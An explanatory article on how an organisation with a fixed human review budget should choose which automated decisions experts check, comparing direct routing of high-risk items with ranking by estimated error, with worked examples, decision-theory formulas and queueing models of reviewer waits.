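# Allocating a fixed human review budget: sending high-risk items straight to experts or reviewing the likeliest errors

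## The review queue, the two rules and the measures

Many organisations let software make routine decisions and have human experts check some of them. The software usually makes more decisions than the experts can check. Suppose a benefits office runs a system that decides 1,000 claims a day, and its experts have time to check 100. Those 100 checks are the office's review budget, which is b = 0.1 as a share of all items. The software alone decides the other 900 claims, so someone has to choose which 100 the experts see. A faster system makes that choice harder because review capacity does not grow when the machines produce more, as *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) notes of people who check AI-written code.

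The office could send every claim on which a mistake would do serious harm straight to an expert, or it could ignore the stakes and use its 100 checks on the claims that the system has most likely got wrong. Both rules use the same number of checks but catch different mistakes.

### Classes of items, and reversals

The automatic-pass class is the routine part of the queue. The office releases these items on the automated decision without a costly check. One example is a renewal from a pensioner whose income has not changed. The expensive class holds items that are not high-risk but need a costly check, by a stronger model or a human, before release. A claim from a self-employed applicant with irregular earnings might belong in this class. An item is high-risk if a wrong decision would do serious harm, however likely the automated decision is to be right. Cutting off the payment that covers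 a family's rent is high-risk even when the evidence for doing so is overwhelming.

The flagger is a rule or a model that marks high-risk items. The rule may be as crude as "every decision to stop a payment". The flagger can mark harmless items and miss dangerous ones.

A reversal is an item on which correct review would turn the automated decision into its opposite, such as a claim that the system refused but the office should have paid. Reversals can occur in any class. Every error is a reversal if the system can only pay or refuse, but a system that can also pay part of a claim or ask for more documents can make errors that are not reversals.

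None of these names is standard across the literature. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026), which examines language models as judges of other models' work, counts 487 "directional errors" separately from 2,035 "tie-aware errors" in a pool of 26,710 judgments. The directional errors seem closely related to reversals. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) reports a "miss rate" of 3.2%, meaning the estimated share of accepted claims that were wrong. The miss rate used below has errors as its denominator, so the two figures can differ widely for the same system. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) surveys a field that describes models as "rejecting" or "abstaining" and uses "coverage" for the share of items that a model decides by itself, which is 0.9 at the benefits office.

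### The two rules as procedures

Direct routing runs like this:

1. The system decides all 1,000 claims.
2. The flagger marks the high-risk ones, without regard to how likely each decision is to be wrong.
3. Experts check the marked claims before they open any other.
4. If any checks are left over, experts spend them on unmarked claims, for instance those in the expensive class.
5. The office releases everything else on the automated decision. When the marked claims outnumber the budget, it must release some of those too, or hold them back for another day.

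Residual review replaces the flagger with an estimate of error:

1. The system decides all 1,000 claims.
2. Automated checks (a second model, say, or a comparison with tax records) correct the errors that they can find.
3. A scoring model estimates, for each claim, the probability that the decision is still wrong.
4. The office sorts the claims by that estimate, whatever the stakes.
5. Experts work down from the top until they have made 100 checks, and the office releases the rest.

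*A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (Muric and Minton, 2026) works out the second rule for a yes-or-no decision. If p is the probability that the right answer is yes, the more likely answer is wrong with probability min(p, 1 − p), which is largest at p = 0.5. So with a fixed budget, experts should check the items with scores nearest 0.5. The result assumes that the scores are accurate and that the reviewers never err.

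Under direct routing, the more claims the flagger marks, the fewer checks remain for ordinary review. If it marks 30 claims, 70 of the 100 checks remain for the others. If it marks 100 or more, none remain, which is complete starvation.

Real review orders often mix the two rules. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026) describes a mixed order for correcting two datasets that pair English sentences with logical formulas. A language model first checks whether each formula is right. Humans always review the items with output that the software cannot parse. They then review the items the model marked with a question mark, followed by those it marked wrong and, if capacity allows, those it marked right. The queue therefore begins with a class fixed by rule and continues as residual review.

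### Reasons to fix a class, and reasons to rank

Sometimes the law determines which class of items must go to human review. California's SB 947 applies from July 1, 2027; the governor signed it on September 30, 2026, according to PYMNTS's *AI Can’t Fire You in California Without a Human*. Under the law, as National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* describes it, when an employer relies "primarily" on an automated system to fire or discipline someone, a human must corroborate the decision, using the information behind the output or other support such as personnel records. If the human cannot corroborate it, the employer cannot use it. This duty applies even when the estimated chance of error is low, and the statute does not provide the reviewers. PYMNTS also reports a companion law, AB 1979, that bars hospitals and clinics from letting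 AI replace a licensed professional's judgment.

An organisation may also adopt such a class voluntarily, because a rule is easy to run and explain afterwards. Hendrickx and colleagues say that stand-alone filters, which decide without using the main model, have the same advantages but often perform worse because they cannot learn from the main model's mistakes.

The more technical reason is distrust of the scores, which may be poorly calibrated. A model's confidence scores are calibrated if they match how often it is right, so 80% of the decisions it gives 80% confidence should be correct. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested 11 models and found that stated confidence averaged 88%, while accuracy was 79%. The models were most overconfident on hard questions and tended to be underconfident on easy tests. On the hardest version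 of a task about life expectancy, they gave 34.2% confidence to answers that had a 9.6% chance of being right.

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, put 200 private multiple-choice questions to 15 models and graded them by the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong). Someone who guesses among four options and always states 25% would score 0.1875, and lower is better. Five of the 15 models did worse than that. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, so an office cannot buy good scores simply by buying the most accurate system. Newer models have since replaced the ones in both tests, and the size of the gaps may have changed.

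The main argument for ranking is that a miscalibrated score can still put items in a useful order. Across the systems *READY or Not* (2026) tested, answers of "yes" were right 85.6% of the time and answers of "indeterminate: medically ambiguous" only 33.6% of the time, yet average stated confidence fell only from 0.894 to 0.797. Anyone who took the lower confidence figure at face value would release answers that are wrong about two times in three. Within each class, however, the score still separated right answers from wrong ones somewhat better than chance. A randomly chosen right answer had a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one between 61% and 67% of the time, depending on the class, compared with 50% by chance.

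That is a weak signal. Disagreement between models may give a stronger one. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, experts found errors in 27.3% of the accepted claims that a second automated judge had disputed, and in 2.2% of accepted claims drawn at random. The comparison rests on five errors among 100 claims, so the twelve-to-one ratio is rough. Still, an expert is evidently more likely to find an error by checking a disputed claim than an arbitrary one, and an expert who confirms a correct high-risk decision has used up a check without changing the outcome.

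### Probability of error and harm

The argument for fixed classes is mostly about how much harm an error would do, while the argument for ranking is about how likely an error is. Systems do not always separate the two. *Reliable Self-Harm Risk Screening via Adaptive Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) describes a pipeline that sends a case to a human either when the models fail to settle on a label or when a model predicts with high confidence that the case needs a specialist. The pipeline treats both alike, which the paper lists as a limitation because a clinician would want to know why a case was sent.

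*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) brings both quantities into one condition. Let q be the probability that the automated decision is correct, L the loss from an error, c the cost of a review, and r the probability that the decision is wrong even after review. Immediate release costs (1 − q)L on average, and review costs c + rL. Review is therefore the cheaper course exactly when

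q < 1 − r − c/L.

With c = 1 and r = 0.05, if an error causes a loss of L = 2, review is worthwhile only when the system has less than a 45% chance of being right. If the loss is L = 100, review is worthwhile whenever that chance is below 94%. No single confidence threshold suits both items, which is a weakness of pure residual review because it selects items by q alone.

The same formula also limits the case for direct routing. The cut-off never rises above 1 − r, or 95% in the example, however large L becomes. Where the automated decision is more reliable than a reviewed one would be, high stakes are a reason not to send it for review. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) also considers whether the reviewer could repair the error at all.

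Chow's *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970) describes an early formal treatment of the choice, a reject rule for a recogniser that may decline to answer. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the yes-or-no form, in which an error has a loss of 1 and a refusal has a loss of c. The system answers yes if the probability of yes is above 1 − c, answers no if it is below c, and otherwise refuses. With c = 0.2, it refuses when the probability is between 0.2 and 0.8. *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) gives the general version, which refuses whenever the expected loss is at least c, so the loss can take harm into account. Chow's rule assigns a loss to each refusal but does not limit the number of refusals. An office with 100 checks would have to find the value of c at which about 100 claims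 a day fall in the refusal range.

Fumera, Roli and Giacinto (2000) show in *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* that the rule also stops being optimal when the probability estimates contain errors, and they propose a separate threshold for each class of answer. *READY or Not* defends a single threshold on the ground that its score keeps some ranking power within every class. That doesn't fully justify a single threshold, because a score can rank items well within each class while the same score corresponds to different success rates in different classes. The success rates above suggest that this happens here, if the routing score behaves like the stated confidence.

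Learning to defer takes the reviewer's accuracy into account, whereas Chow's rule assigns the same penalty to every refusal, as if the reviewer were equally accurate on every item. In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) replace the constant penalty with the loss the reviewer would incur on each item, and show that the two approaches coincide when that loss is constant. In their example, a model is poor at detecting a non-pigmented form of melanoma, but the doctor is worse, so the model should decide even when it is uncertain. *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (2022) makes the general point that humans may be just as inaccurate as the model on cases where the model is uncertain.

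Mozannar and Sontag (2020) gave the problem a standard formulation in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, with one loss for the human and the machine together. Much of the work on learning to defer leaves out the budget. Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024) point out in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* that if one expert outperforms the model and every colleague, the unconstrained optimum sends that expert every case. Their method adds limits on each reviewer's workload and unequal costs for different errors.

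### What to measure

Three measures are enough to compare the rules at the same budget. The high-risk miss rate is the fraction of automated errors on high-risk items that remain after review. The reversal miss rate is the same fraction for reversals. Overall error is the share of all final decisions, reviewed or not, that are wrong.

Suppose the system gets 80 of a day's 1,000 claims wrong. Ten of the errors are on high-risk claims and 20 are reversals, with some overlap. The experts check 100 claims and correct 30 errors, including seven of the high-risk ones and eight of the reversals. This leaves a high-risk miss rate of 30%, a reversal miss rate of 60% and an overall error of 5%. If they had checked a different 100 claims, they might have corrected 45 errors but only two of the high-risk ones. Overall error would then have been 3.5%, and the high-risk miss rate 80%. Which choice is better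 depends on how much worse the high-risk errors are than the others.

Rankings can also unintentionally favour one kind of error over another. In *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, the same learned ranking at the same budget captured 13.7% of the directional errors and 4.5% of the tie-aware errors.

Work on the reject option usually measures accuracy only on the items the model decides itself. Overall error also includes the items sent to reviewers, so it rises when a reviewer turns a correct decision into a wrong one. The miss rates do not include these reviewer mistakes, because they cover only errors the system made. They are also harder to obtain, since a review log has no entry for an error that nobody looked at.

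A high-risk error can survive direct routing in three ways, and the three that remained on the first day above might have been one of each:

- The flagger never marked the claim, and no leftover check happened to reach it.
- The flagger marked it, but the budget ran out first.
- An expert checked it and got it wrong.

If unmarked claims get no review, the high-risk miss rate is 1 − fkh, where f is the share of high-risk errors that the flagger marks, k is the share of those that the budget reaches, and h is the share of those that the expert corrects. On that day f = 9/10, k = 8/9 and h = 7/8, so fkh = 0.7 and the miss rate is 0.3. Residual review doesn't use the flag, so the first two ways of missing a high-risk error are replaced by one, in which the estimate of error was too low to bring the claim within the budget.

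Hiring more experts raises k but doesn't help with claims the flagger missed. Making the flagger flag more claims raises f, but it also sends more claims to the same 100 review places, so k may fall by more than f rises.

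## The arithmetic of a fixed budget

This example uses invented numbers for another day at the benefits office. After the automated checks, 70 of the 1,000 decisions are still wrong, and 24 of those errors are reversals.

| Class | Items | Errors | Error rate | Reversals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk | 80 | 12 | 15% | 6 |
| Expensive | 220 | 44 | 20% | 11 |
| Automatic-pass | 700 | 14 | 2% | 7 |

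To keep the arithmetic simple, this example assumes that experts correct every error they see and that the flagger marks exactly the 80 high-risk claims. The scoring model gives every claim in a class the same score, equal to that class's true error rate, so the office chooses at random within a class. The results are averages, so some include half an error.

Direct routing checks the high-risk claims first and then the expensive ones. Residual review checks the 220 expensive claims first, because they are wrong most often, and then the high-risk ones. With 100 checks, direct routing uses 80 on high-risk claims and corrects all 12 errors there. The other 20 checks go to expensive claims and correct four errors, so 54 of the 70 errors remain. Residual review uses all 100 checks on expensive claims and corrects 20 errors, leaving 50.

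| Budget | Errors left: direct | Errors left: residual | High-risk miss rate: direct | High-risk miss rate: residual | Reversal miss rate: direct | Reversal miss rate: residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 62.5 | 60 | 37.5% | 100% | 84% | 90% |
| 100 | 54 | 50 | 0% | 100% | 71% | 79% |
| 200 | 34 | 30 | 0% | 100% | 50% | 58% |
| 300 | 14 | 14 | 0% | 0% | 29% | 29% |

Direct routing raises overall error only slightly here. Each check that it moves from an expensive claim to a high-risk one corrects 0.15 errors on average instead of 0.20, so checking all 80 high-risk claims leaves 80 × 0.05 = 4 more errors uncorrected. At a budget of 100 checks, overall error is 5.4% instead of 5.0%, but the office corrects all 12 high-risk errors instead of none. The 100% miss rate under residual review is an extreme result of the crude scoring model. A better model would rank some doubtful high-risk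 claims above most of the expensive ones.

Direct routing also leaves fewer reversals, even though it corrects fewer errors. In this example, half the errors in high-risk claims are reversals, compared with a quarter of the errors in expensive claims, so checks find reversals in 7.5% of high-risk claims and 5% of expensive claims. With other numbers, direct routing could leave more reversals. A score that predicts errors and a score that predicts reversals can rank the same claims differently, so an office that cares mainly about reversals should use the score that predicts them.

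At a budget of 300, reviewers have checked the same 300 claims under both rules, and the reversal miss rate is 29% under each. The missed reversals, 7 of 24, are all in the automatic-pass class, which reviewers reach only after finishing the other two classes. Because that class contains one reversal per 100 claims, halving the miss rate would take 350 more checks, compared with the 300 needed to clear both of the other classes.

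### Starvation and false flags

Let h be the share of all items that the flagger marks. While h is smaller than b, direct routing leaves b − h for ordinary review. As a share of the budget, that is

1 − h/b.

With b = 10% and h = 8%, as in the example, 20 of the 100 checks are left for ordinary review. If the flagger marks 9% of claims instead, those ten extra flags per thousand claims halve ordinary review to 10 checks. A rise in h from 2% to 3% would also add ten flags, but would only reduce ordinary review from 80 checks to 70. Each extra flag therefore takes a larger share of the remaining ordinary checks as h approaches b. An office that tracks only its total number of reviews will not notice, because the total stays at 100.

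A rise in volume has the same effect. If the office receives 2,000 claims with the same mix and still has 100 checks, h remains 8% but b falls to 5%. The flagger marks 160 claims, so 60 of them and all the ordinary claims go without review.

A flagger that makes mistakes uses up the budget faster. Suppose 3% of claims are truly high-risk, and the flagger marks 90% of those and 5% of all the others. The share it marks is

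0.90 × 3% + 0.05 × 97% = 2.70% + 4.85% = 7.55%.

Almost two-thirds of the flags are false. With a 10% budget, the flags leave 24.5% of the checks for ordinary review, whereas the true flags alone would leave 73%. Catching every high-risk claim instead of 90% would raise h by only 0.3 percentage points. The false-positive rate matters far more because it applies to the other 97% of claims. If it rises from 5% to just over 7.5%, the flags fill the whole budget.

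The harm from false flags depends on which claims are flagged. Checking an expensive claim is reasonable even if the flag was false. But if all 48.5 false flags per thousand fall on automatic-pass claims, reviewing them corrects about one error, while the same number of checks on expensive claims would correct nearly ten.

### Break-even weights

The results above do not settle which rule is better, because they count high-risk errors and other errors separately. Let w be the harm of a high-risk error compared with that of any other error. Moving a check from an expensive claim to a high-risk one gives up 0.20 expected corrections and gains 0.15, each worth w. The two are equal when

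w = 0.20/0.15 = 1.33.

So direct routing is the better rule if a high-risk error is more than a third worse than an ordinary one. Most errors that anyone would call high-risk should meet that condition.

The break-even weight is higher when high-risk claims take longer to review. If they take 15 minutes and other claims take five, an expert corrects 0.01 errors per minute on high-risk claims and 0.04 on expensive ones, so the break-even weight becomes 4. With 500 minutes, experts could check 100 expensive claims and correct 20 errors, or check 33 high-risk claims and correct five. Clearing all 80 high-risk claims would take 1,200 minutes. If review times differ, h and b should both be in minutes, because an office that counts only items may think it can do more checks when its experts have no time left. Good figures for review time may be hard to find. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower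 Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of checks on American food-assistance cases, uses 10 minutes for an ordinary check of one category and repeats the calculation with 5 and 20.

A better ranking also raises the break-even weight. Suppose again that every check takes the same time, but the scoring model now ranks the claims that are not high-risk so that the first 20 contain 10 errors and the first 100 contain 35. With 100 checks, direct routing corrects 12 high-risk errors and 10 others, while residual review corrects 35 others. The two methods are equally good when 12w + 10 = 35, so w is about 2.1. This still assumes that the model cannot rank the high-risk claims. If it could, residual review would also find some of those 12 errors, and the break-even weight would be higher.

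Even with a perfect ranking, reviewers cannot correct more errors than the number of reviews they can do. *Risk Is Not Review Value* shows that with B reviews and W errors, where B is smaller than W, the share of errors that nobody reviews is at least 1 − B/W. With 50 reviews and 70 errors, at least 20 errors, or 29%, remain. Residual review with the crude scoring model leaves 60, which is 40 more than the minimum, because the scores don't show exactly which claims are wrong.

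### Capping direct routing

An office might compromise by limiting direct routing to 60 of its 100 checks. Those 60 checks correct nine high-risk errors, and the other 40 correct eight errors on expensive claims. That leaves 53 errors and a high-risk miss rate of 25%. Compared with full direct routing, the compromise leaves one fewer error overall but misses three high-risk errors.

If items are chosen at random within each class, this compromise is never better than both pure rules. The exchange rate is the same for every check, so the office should review all of the high-risk class first if w is above 1.33 and leave it until last if w is below 1.33.

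A cap can be the best choice when the ranking is good, because the later checks on expensive claims then find fewer errors than the first ones. Add to the better scoring model above the assumption that its first 40 expensive claims contain 18 errors. With 100 checks:

- Full direct routing corrects 12 high-risk errors and 10 others.
- The cap of 60 corrects nine high-risk errors and 18 others.
- Residual review corrects no high-risk errors and 35 others.

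The cap now does the most good if w is between about 1.9 and 2.7. It would do even more if the office could tell which 20 flagged claims were safest to skip. A cap also keeps flagged claims from using up the whole review budget. If the flagger suddenly marks 150 claims instead of 80, ordinary review keeps its 40 checks, although the experts see only 60 of the 150.

An office that is unwilling to put a number on w could instead limit high-risk errors, as *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* does in its routing problem. The paper minimises expected loss and review cost while keeping critical error rates under fixed ceilings and the share of reviewed items within capacity. In the example with random choice, a ceiling of 25% on the high-risk miss rate requires 60 checks on high-risk claims, and the other 40 are best used on expensive ones. The result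 is the same 53 errors, but 60 is now the minimum number of high-risk checks rather than the maximum. Lowering the ceiling from 25% to zero would result in one more error overall. A manager may find it easier to decide whether that is acceptable than to choose a weight.

### The price of a review

The shadow price of a scarce resource is the value of one more unit of it. If all errors count equally, the shadow price of a check at a budget of 100 is 0.20, the average number of errors corrected by the best use of one more check. It stays at 0.20 until the office has reviewed all 220 expensive claims, drops to 0.15 for the 80 high-risk claims, and then drops to 0.02. Another 100 checks would therefore correct 16 more errors in an office that has 200 checks, but only two more in an office that has 300.

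Okati, De and Gomez-Rodriguez (2021), in *Differentiable Learning Under Triage*, prove a general version. Let d be the expected loss if the model decides an item minus the expected loss if a human decides it. When humans can take at most a share b of the items, the lowest average loss comes from sending them the items for which d exceeds a threshold t. The budget determines t, which is the value of τ (zero or more) that minimises

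τb + E[max(d − τ, 0)],

where E is the average over all items. In the example, with b = 0.1, the expression is 0.07 at τ = 0, 0.026 at τ = 0.15 and 0.02 at τ = 0.20, and it rises after that. So t is 0.20, the shadow price found above. The minimum of 0.02 is also informative, because it is the number of errors that the best rule corrects per item, or 20 per thousand claims. All 220 expensive claims sit exactly at the threshold, so the office has to choose 100 of them by lot.

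Under the theorem, the better rule depends on the loss, which can include harm. If every error counts as one, the threshold gives residual review, adjusted for the reviewer's own expected errors. If a high-risk error counts as w, and w is above 1.33, the high-risk claims in the example come first and the result looks like direct routing. Direct routing is wasteful only where the flagged class contains many items that the system almost certainly has right.

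In *The Algorithmic Automation Problem*, Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019) set out a broader problem, in which the planner also decides how much effort to spend on each item. The budget might cover one doctor looking at many cases or several doctors looking at a few. They tried simple versions on retinal photographs used to diagnose diabetic eye disease. Replacing the doctors with an algorithm reduced the error rate from about 5.5% to 4%. Giving the algorithm only some of the photographs and concentrating the doctors' effort on the rest reduced it to about 3.5%.

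Raghu and colleagues also let the planner weight an algorithm's error more heavily than a human's. Even with a very large weight, the planner would not send every photograph to the doctors, because the algorithm made no errors on roughly 40% of them, and any weight multiplied by zero errors is zero. The same reasoning applies to high stakes. At the benefits office, 68 of the 80 high-risk decisions were already right, so if the office could identify those 68, no value of w would justify reviewing them.

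The benefit given up elsewhere by checking one item also depends on how busy the reviewers are. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, derive a rule in which a reviewer checks a draft only if its chance of being wrong is above θ/(κK). Here θ is the loss from taking reviewer time away from the rest of the queue, κ is the rate at which checking removes risk, and K is the loss from an error that escapes. With κ = 2 and K = 10, the cut-off is 5% when θ is 1 and 20% when θ is 4. Raising K to 100 lowers the cut-off at θ = 4 to 2%. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) uses a different model of congestion and proves that the loss from sending one more item to the experts never falls as their queue grows. A fixed daily budget leaves out these delays, so the benefit given up by using one check changes only when the number of checks or the mix of claims changes.

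### When reviews take different times

If some reviews take longer than others, the office should rank claims by the harm a review would prevent per minute. Choosing which claims to review is then a knapsack problem, in which someone has to pack the most valuable set of items into a bag with a weight limit. Packing by value per unit of weight is usually good but not always optimal. Suppose an expert has 15 minutes left. One claim takes five minutes and would prevent 0.30 units of harm, or 0.06 per minute. Another takes all 15 minutes and would prevent 0.75 units, or 0.05 per minute. An expert who follows the ranking reviews the first claim and no longer has time for the second, so the review prevents 0.30 units of harm instead of 0.75.

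Mistakes like this matter less when there are many items. *Optimal Policy Learning under Budget and Coverage Constraints* (Cerulli, 2026) studies how to allocate training places, for example, among people who differ in cost and expected benefit. If the planner could treat fractions of a person, the best plan would treat at most two people fractionally. Cerulli uses this to show that the best plan with whole people falls short of the fractional plan by at most twice the largest individual benefit. That loss is small when spread over hundreds of people, and the same reasoning should hold for hundreds of reviews. An office can therefore rank reviews by benefit per minute without worrying about how to fill the last few minutes of the day, unless a handful of very long reviews take up much of the budget.

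Cerulli's planner must also treat a minimum number of people, which adds a second price. The planner treats someone when

benefit − λ × cost + ν ≥ 0,

where λ is the price of the budget and ν is a bonus that the minimum creates. Without the minimum, ν is zero and the rule reduces to benefit per unit of cost. Cerulli's minimum applies to everyone, so the bonus does too. A rule that requires a certain number of high-risk reviews would give the bonus to high-risk items only. In the equal-time example with random choice, it is worth 0.05 errors per review, the difference between 0.20 and 0.15, and 80 such reviews cost the four errors in the first comparison.

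Simple ranking can go wrong when such a minimum binds and costs vary a lot. In Cerulli's simulations of this situation, ranking by the ratio of benefit to cost misallocated places, while a method that searched for the right price stayed close to the optimum. An office legally required to review some class of slow cases faces much the same problem. It should reserve time for the required reviews and then rank the rest, because a single list sorted by benefit per minute may not contain enough of the required cases.

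### Two thresholds and the review condition

For yes-or-no decisions, Muric and Minton turn the ranking into two cut-offs on the probability that the right answer is yes. The system refuses claims below the lower cut-off, pays those above the upper one, and sends the rest to experts. A wider band between the cut-offs uses more checks, so the budget determines its width. If the office wants as many correct decisions as possible, the band is centred on 0.5, however the scores are distributed.

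Muric and Minton's first objective counts only true positives, which here are claims that the office rightly pays. Under this objective, the upper cut-off makes no difference, because a deserving claim near the top gets paid whether the system or an expert approves it. The centred band depends on also counting correct refusals.

With perfect reviewers and equal harms, a shadow price of 0.2 per check sends claims with scores between 0.2 and 0.8 to review. This is the same band in which Chow's rule gives no answer when withholding one has a loss of 0.2. Unequal harms move the band. Suppose that wrongly refusing a claim does four times as much harm as wrongly paying one. If p is the probability that the claim deserves payment, a review prevents expected harm of min(4p, 1 − p), which is largest at p = 0.2. At a shadow price of 0.2, experts should see claims with scores between 0.05 and 0.8. Ranking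 claims by the expected harm a review prevents can therefore account for stakes without a separate high-risk class, provided the office can say how harmful each mistake is.

Muric and Minton give another case in which the band moves. The F1 score combines precision (the share of paid claims that deserved payment) with recall (the share of deserving claims that were paid). With calibrated scores, the best single cut-off for F1 is half the best attainable F1, so it is never above 0.5, and the most useful items to review may lie unevenly around it. In a simulation of 10,000 items with scores concentrated near 0 and 1, reviewing 20% gave an F1 of about 0.93 at best, and further reviews added less and less. On their own record-matching system, F1 was above 0.985 with fewer than 3% of pairs reviewed, but they had no correct answers to check those pairs against and calculated F1 by assuming the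 scores were calibrated. An overconfident system would look just as good on that test, so the result is weak evidence of accuracy.

The review condition from the previous section, q < 1 − r − c/L, covers stakes and imperfect reviewers together, but it assumes that a check is available. When the budget is full, a check on one claim displaces a check on another, so the shadow price λ, in the same units as the loss L, has to be added to the review cost c:

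q < 1 − r − (c + λ)/L.

In the example, the automated decision on a high-risk claim is right with probability q = 0.85. With perfect reviewers (r = 0), no direct cost and λ = 0.20, the review condition holds when L is above 1.33, so the break-even weight is a special case of that condition.

The result is sensitive to reviewer mistakes. Suppose 5% of decisions in every class are still wrong after review. Reviewing a high-risk claim then removes 0.10 errors on average and reviewing an expensive one removes 0.15, so the break-even weight rises from 1.33 to 1.5. Automatic-pass claims start with a 2% error rate, so reviewing all 700 would increase the number of errors from 14 to 35. Experts probably make fewer mistakes on easy claims than on hard ones, which would reduce this effect, but more review can lower the number of errors in the automatic-pass class only if the experts' error rate there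 is below 2%. Some errors that reviewers notice also have no obvious correction, a problem that the benchmark experiments measure.

### From errors caught to errors released

An office may also want to know how many of the decisions it releases without review are wrong. Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Auditing the Judge*, show that this residual risk follows directly from the share of errors that reviewers see, which they call error recall. If e is the error rate before review and R is the error recall, the residual risk is

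e × (1 − R)/(1 − b).

The proof is by counting. Of N items, Ne are wrong and Ne(1 − R) of those go unreviewed, while the office releases N(1 − b) items without review. With a budget of 100 reviews, reviewers see 16 of the 70 errors under direct routing, so 54 of the 900 released decisions are wrong, or 6.0%. Under residual review they see 20, so 50 of the 900 are wrong, or 5.6%. These rates are higher than the overall error rates of 5.4% and 5.0% because the denominator excludes the reviewed claims, which are all now correct.

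Recall and residual risk are therefore one piece of evidence, and a vendor that reports improvements in both on the same items at the same budget has reported one improvement twice. Neither measure accounts for the stakes of an error. Residual review leaves a lower residual risk, 5.6% against 6.0%, but it releases all 80 high-risk claims unchecked, and 15% of those are wrong. The identity also holds within a class, so the office can see this by applying it to the high-risk claims separately.

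AUROC is the chance that a random right answer scores higher than a random wrong one. Gulati and Wunder prove that error recall, averaged over all budgets from 0% to 100%, equals e/2 + (1 − e) × AUROC. AUROC therefore gives as much weight to an 80% budget as to a 5% budget, although few offices could ever review 80% of their decisions.

In their experiments, three small open models solved mathematics problems and then judged their own answers. The judge score was the probability the model gave to "yes" when judging an answer, and the probe score came from a small classifier trained on the model's internal activations. For Qwen2.5 7B on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, the judge's AUROC was 0.873 and the probe's was 0.858, a gap within the margin of error. But with a 5% review budget, the probe caught 40% of the errors and the judge caught 31%. An office choosing by AUROC might have picked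 the judge and caught fewer errors.

Recall can also mislead, because a fixed budget limits the share of errors that reviewers can catch. Llama 3.1 8B got 49.4% of its answers wrong on MATH, a harder set than GSM8K, so reviewing 5% of them could catch at most about 10.1% of the errors. The probe reached that limit, and practically every answer it selected was wrong. With the same budget, it caught 48.7% of Gemma 3 12B's errors on GSM8K, but only about six in ten of the answers it selected were wrong. The probe therefore made better use of the reviewers' time on the Llama answers, despite the lower recall.

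## Queueing models of overloaded reviewers

In a working office, claims arrive one after another rather than in the single pile implied by a daily budget, and a claim has to wait if no expert is free. Overload delays claims if the office holds them all until they are reviewed, but leaves some unreviewed if the office releases those that have waited too long. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, relates the wait to how busy the reviewers are and which items they take first.

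### High-risk items first

Suppose that one expert reviews every claim that the office sends for review. The expert takes high-risk claims before ordinary ones, follows the order of arrival within each class, and never breaks off a review to start another. The load of a class is the review time that its claims need, as a share of the expert's working time. If four high-risk claims arrive in an average hour and each takes six minutes, they need 24 minutes of every 60, which is a load of 0.4. Let r1 be the load of the high-risk claims and r2 the load of the ordinary ones. In *Priority Assignment in Waiting Line Problems* (1954), Alan Cobham derived the average waits in such a line:

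W1 = W0/(1 − r1)

W2 = W0/((1 − r1)(1 − r1 − r2))

W1 is the average time a high-risk claim waits before its review begins, and W2 is the same for an ordinary claim. W0 is the average time a new claim waits for the expert to finish the review in progress, counting zero if the expert is free. It equals aE[S²]/2, where a is the number of claims arriving per unit of time and E[S²] is the average of the squared review time. If every review takes exactly six minutes and the total load is 0.95, a new claim finds the expert busy 95% of the time, with an average of three minutes left in the review, so W0 is 0.95 × 3 = 2.85 minutes.

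| Order of review, at a total load of 0.95 | High-risk wait | Ordinary wait |
|---|---|---|
| First come, first served | 20 W0 (57 minutes) | 20 W0 (57 minutes) |
| High-risk first, r1 = 0.4 | 1.7 W0 (5 minutes) | 33 W0 (95 minutes) |
| High-risk first, r1 = 0.8 | 5 W0 (14 minutes) | 100 W0 (4 hours 45 minutes) |

The expert is equally busy in all three rows. An ordinary claim has an average of 20 W0 of work ahead of it when it arrives, because the order of review does not change the total amount of work. While it waits, new high-risk claims go ahead of it. They take a share r1 of the expert's time, leaving only 1 − r1 for the original 20 W0. When r1 is 0.8, clearing that work takes five times as long as it would if the expert did nothing else.

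The ordinary wait also depends on 1 − r1 − r2, the fraction of the expert's time that is spare, so it can grow without limit before high-risk claims take up all of the expert's time. If r2 stays at 0.15 while r1 rises from 0.80 to 0.84, the high-risk wait goes from 5 to about 6 W0, and the ordinary wait from 100 to 625 W0. (W0 itself rises by about 4%.) At r1 = 0.85 the ordinary wait has no finite average, although high-risk claims occupy only 85% of the expert's time. The remaining 15% is just enough to review ordinary claims at the average rate they arrive, which leaves no spare time to work off the backlog that each busy spell adds.

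The formula does not hold under permanent overload. Cobham first stated that it did, and published a correction in *Priority Assignment* (1955) after John Danskin pointed out the error. Under overload, high-risk items can still have a finite wait if r1 is below 1, but W0 has to reflect that the expert is never idle. Kesten and Runnenburg, in *Priority in waiting line problems*, reworked the single-server case after questions from the Philips factories in Eindhoven. They wrote that they had not understood Cobham's proof, and derived the average waits another way.

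The formulas allow any distribution of review times, but they assume that claims arrive randomly and independently. In practice, flagged claims may arrive in clumps, for instance after a rule change, which lengthens the queue even when the average load is the same.

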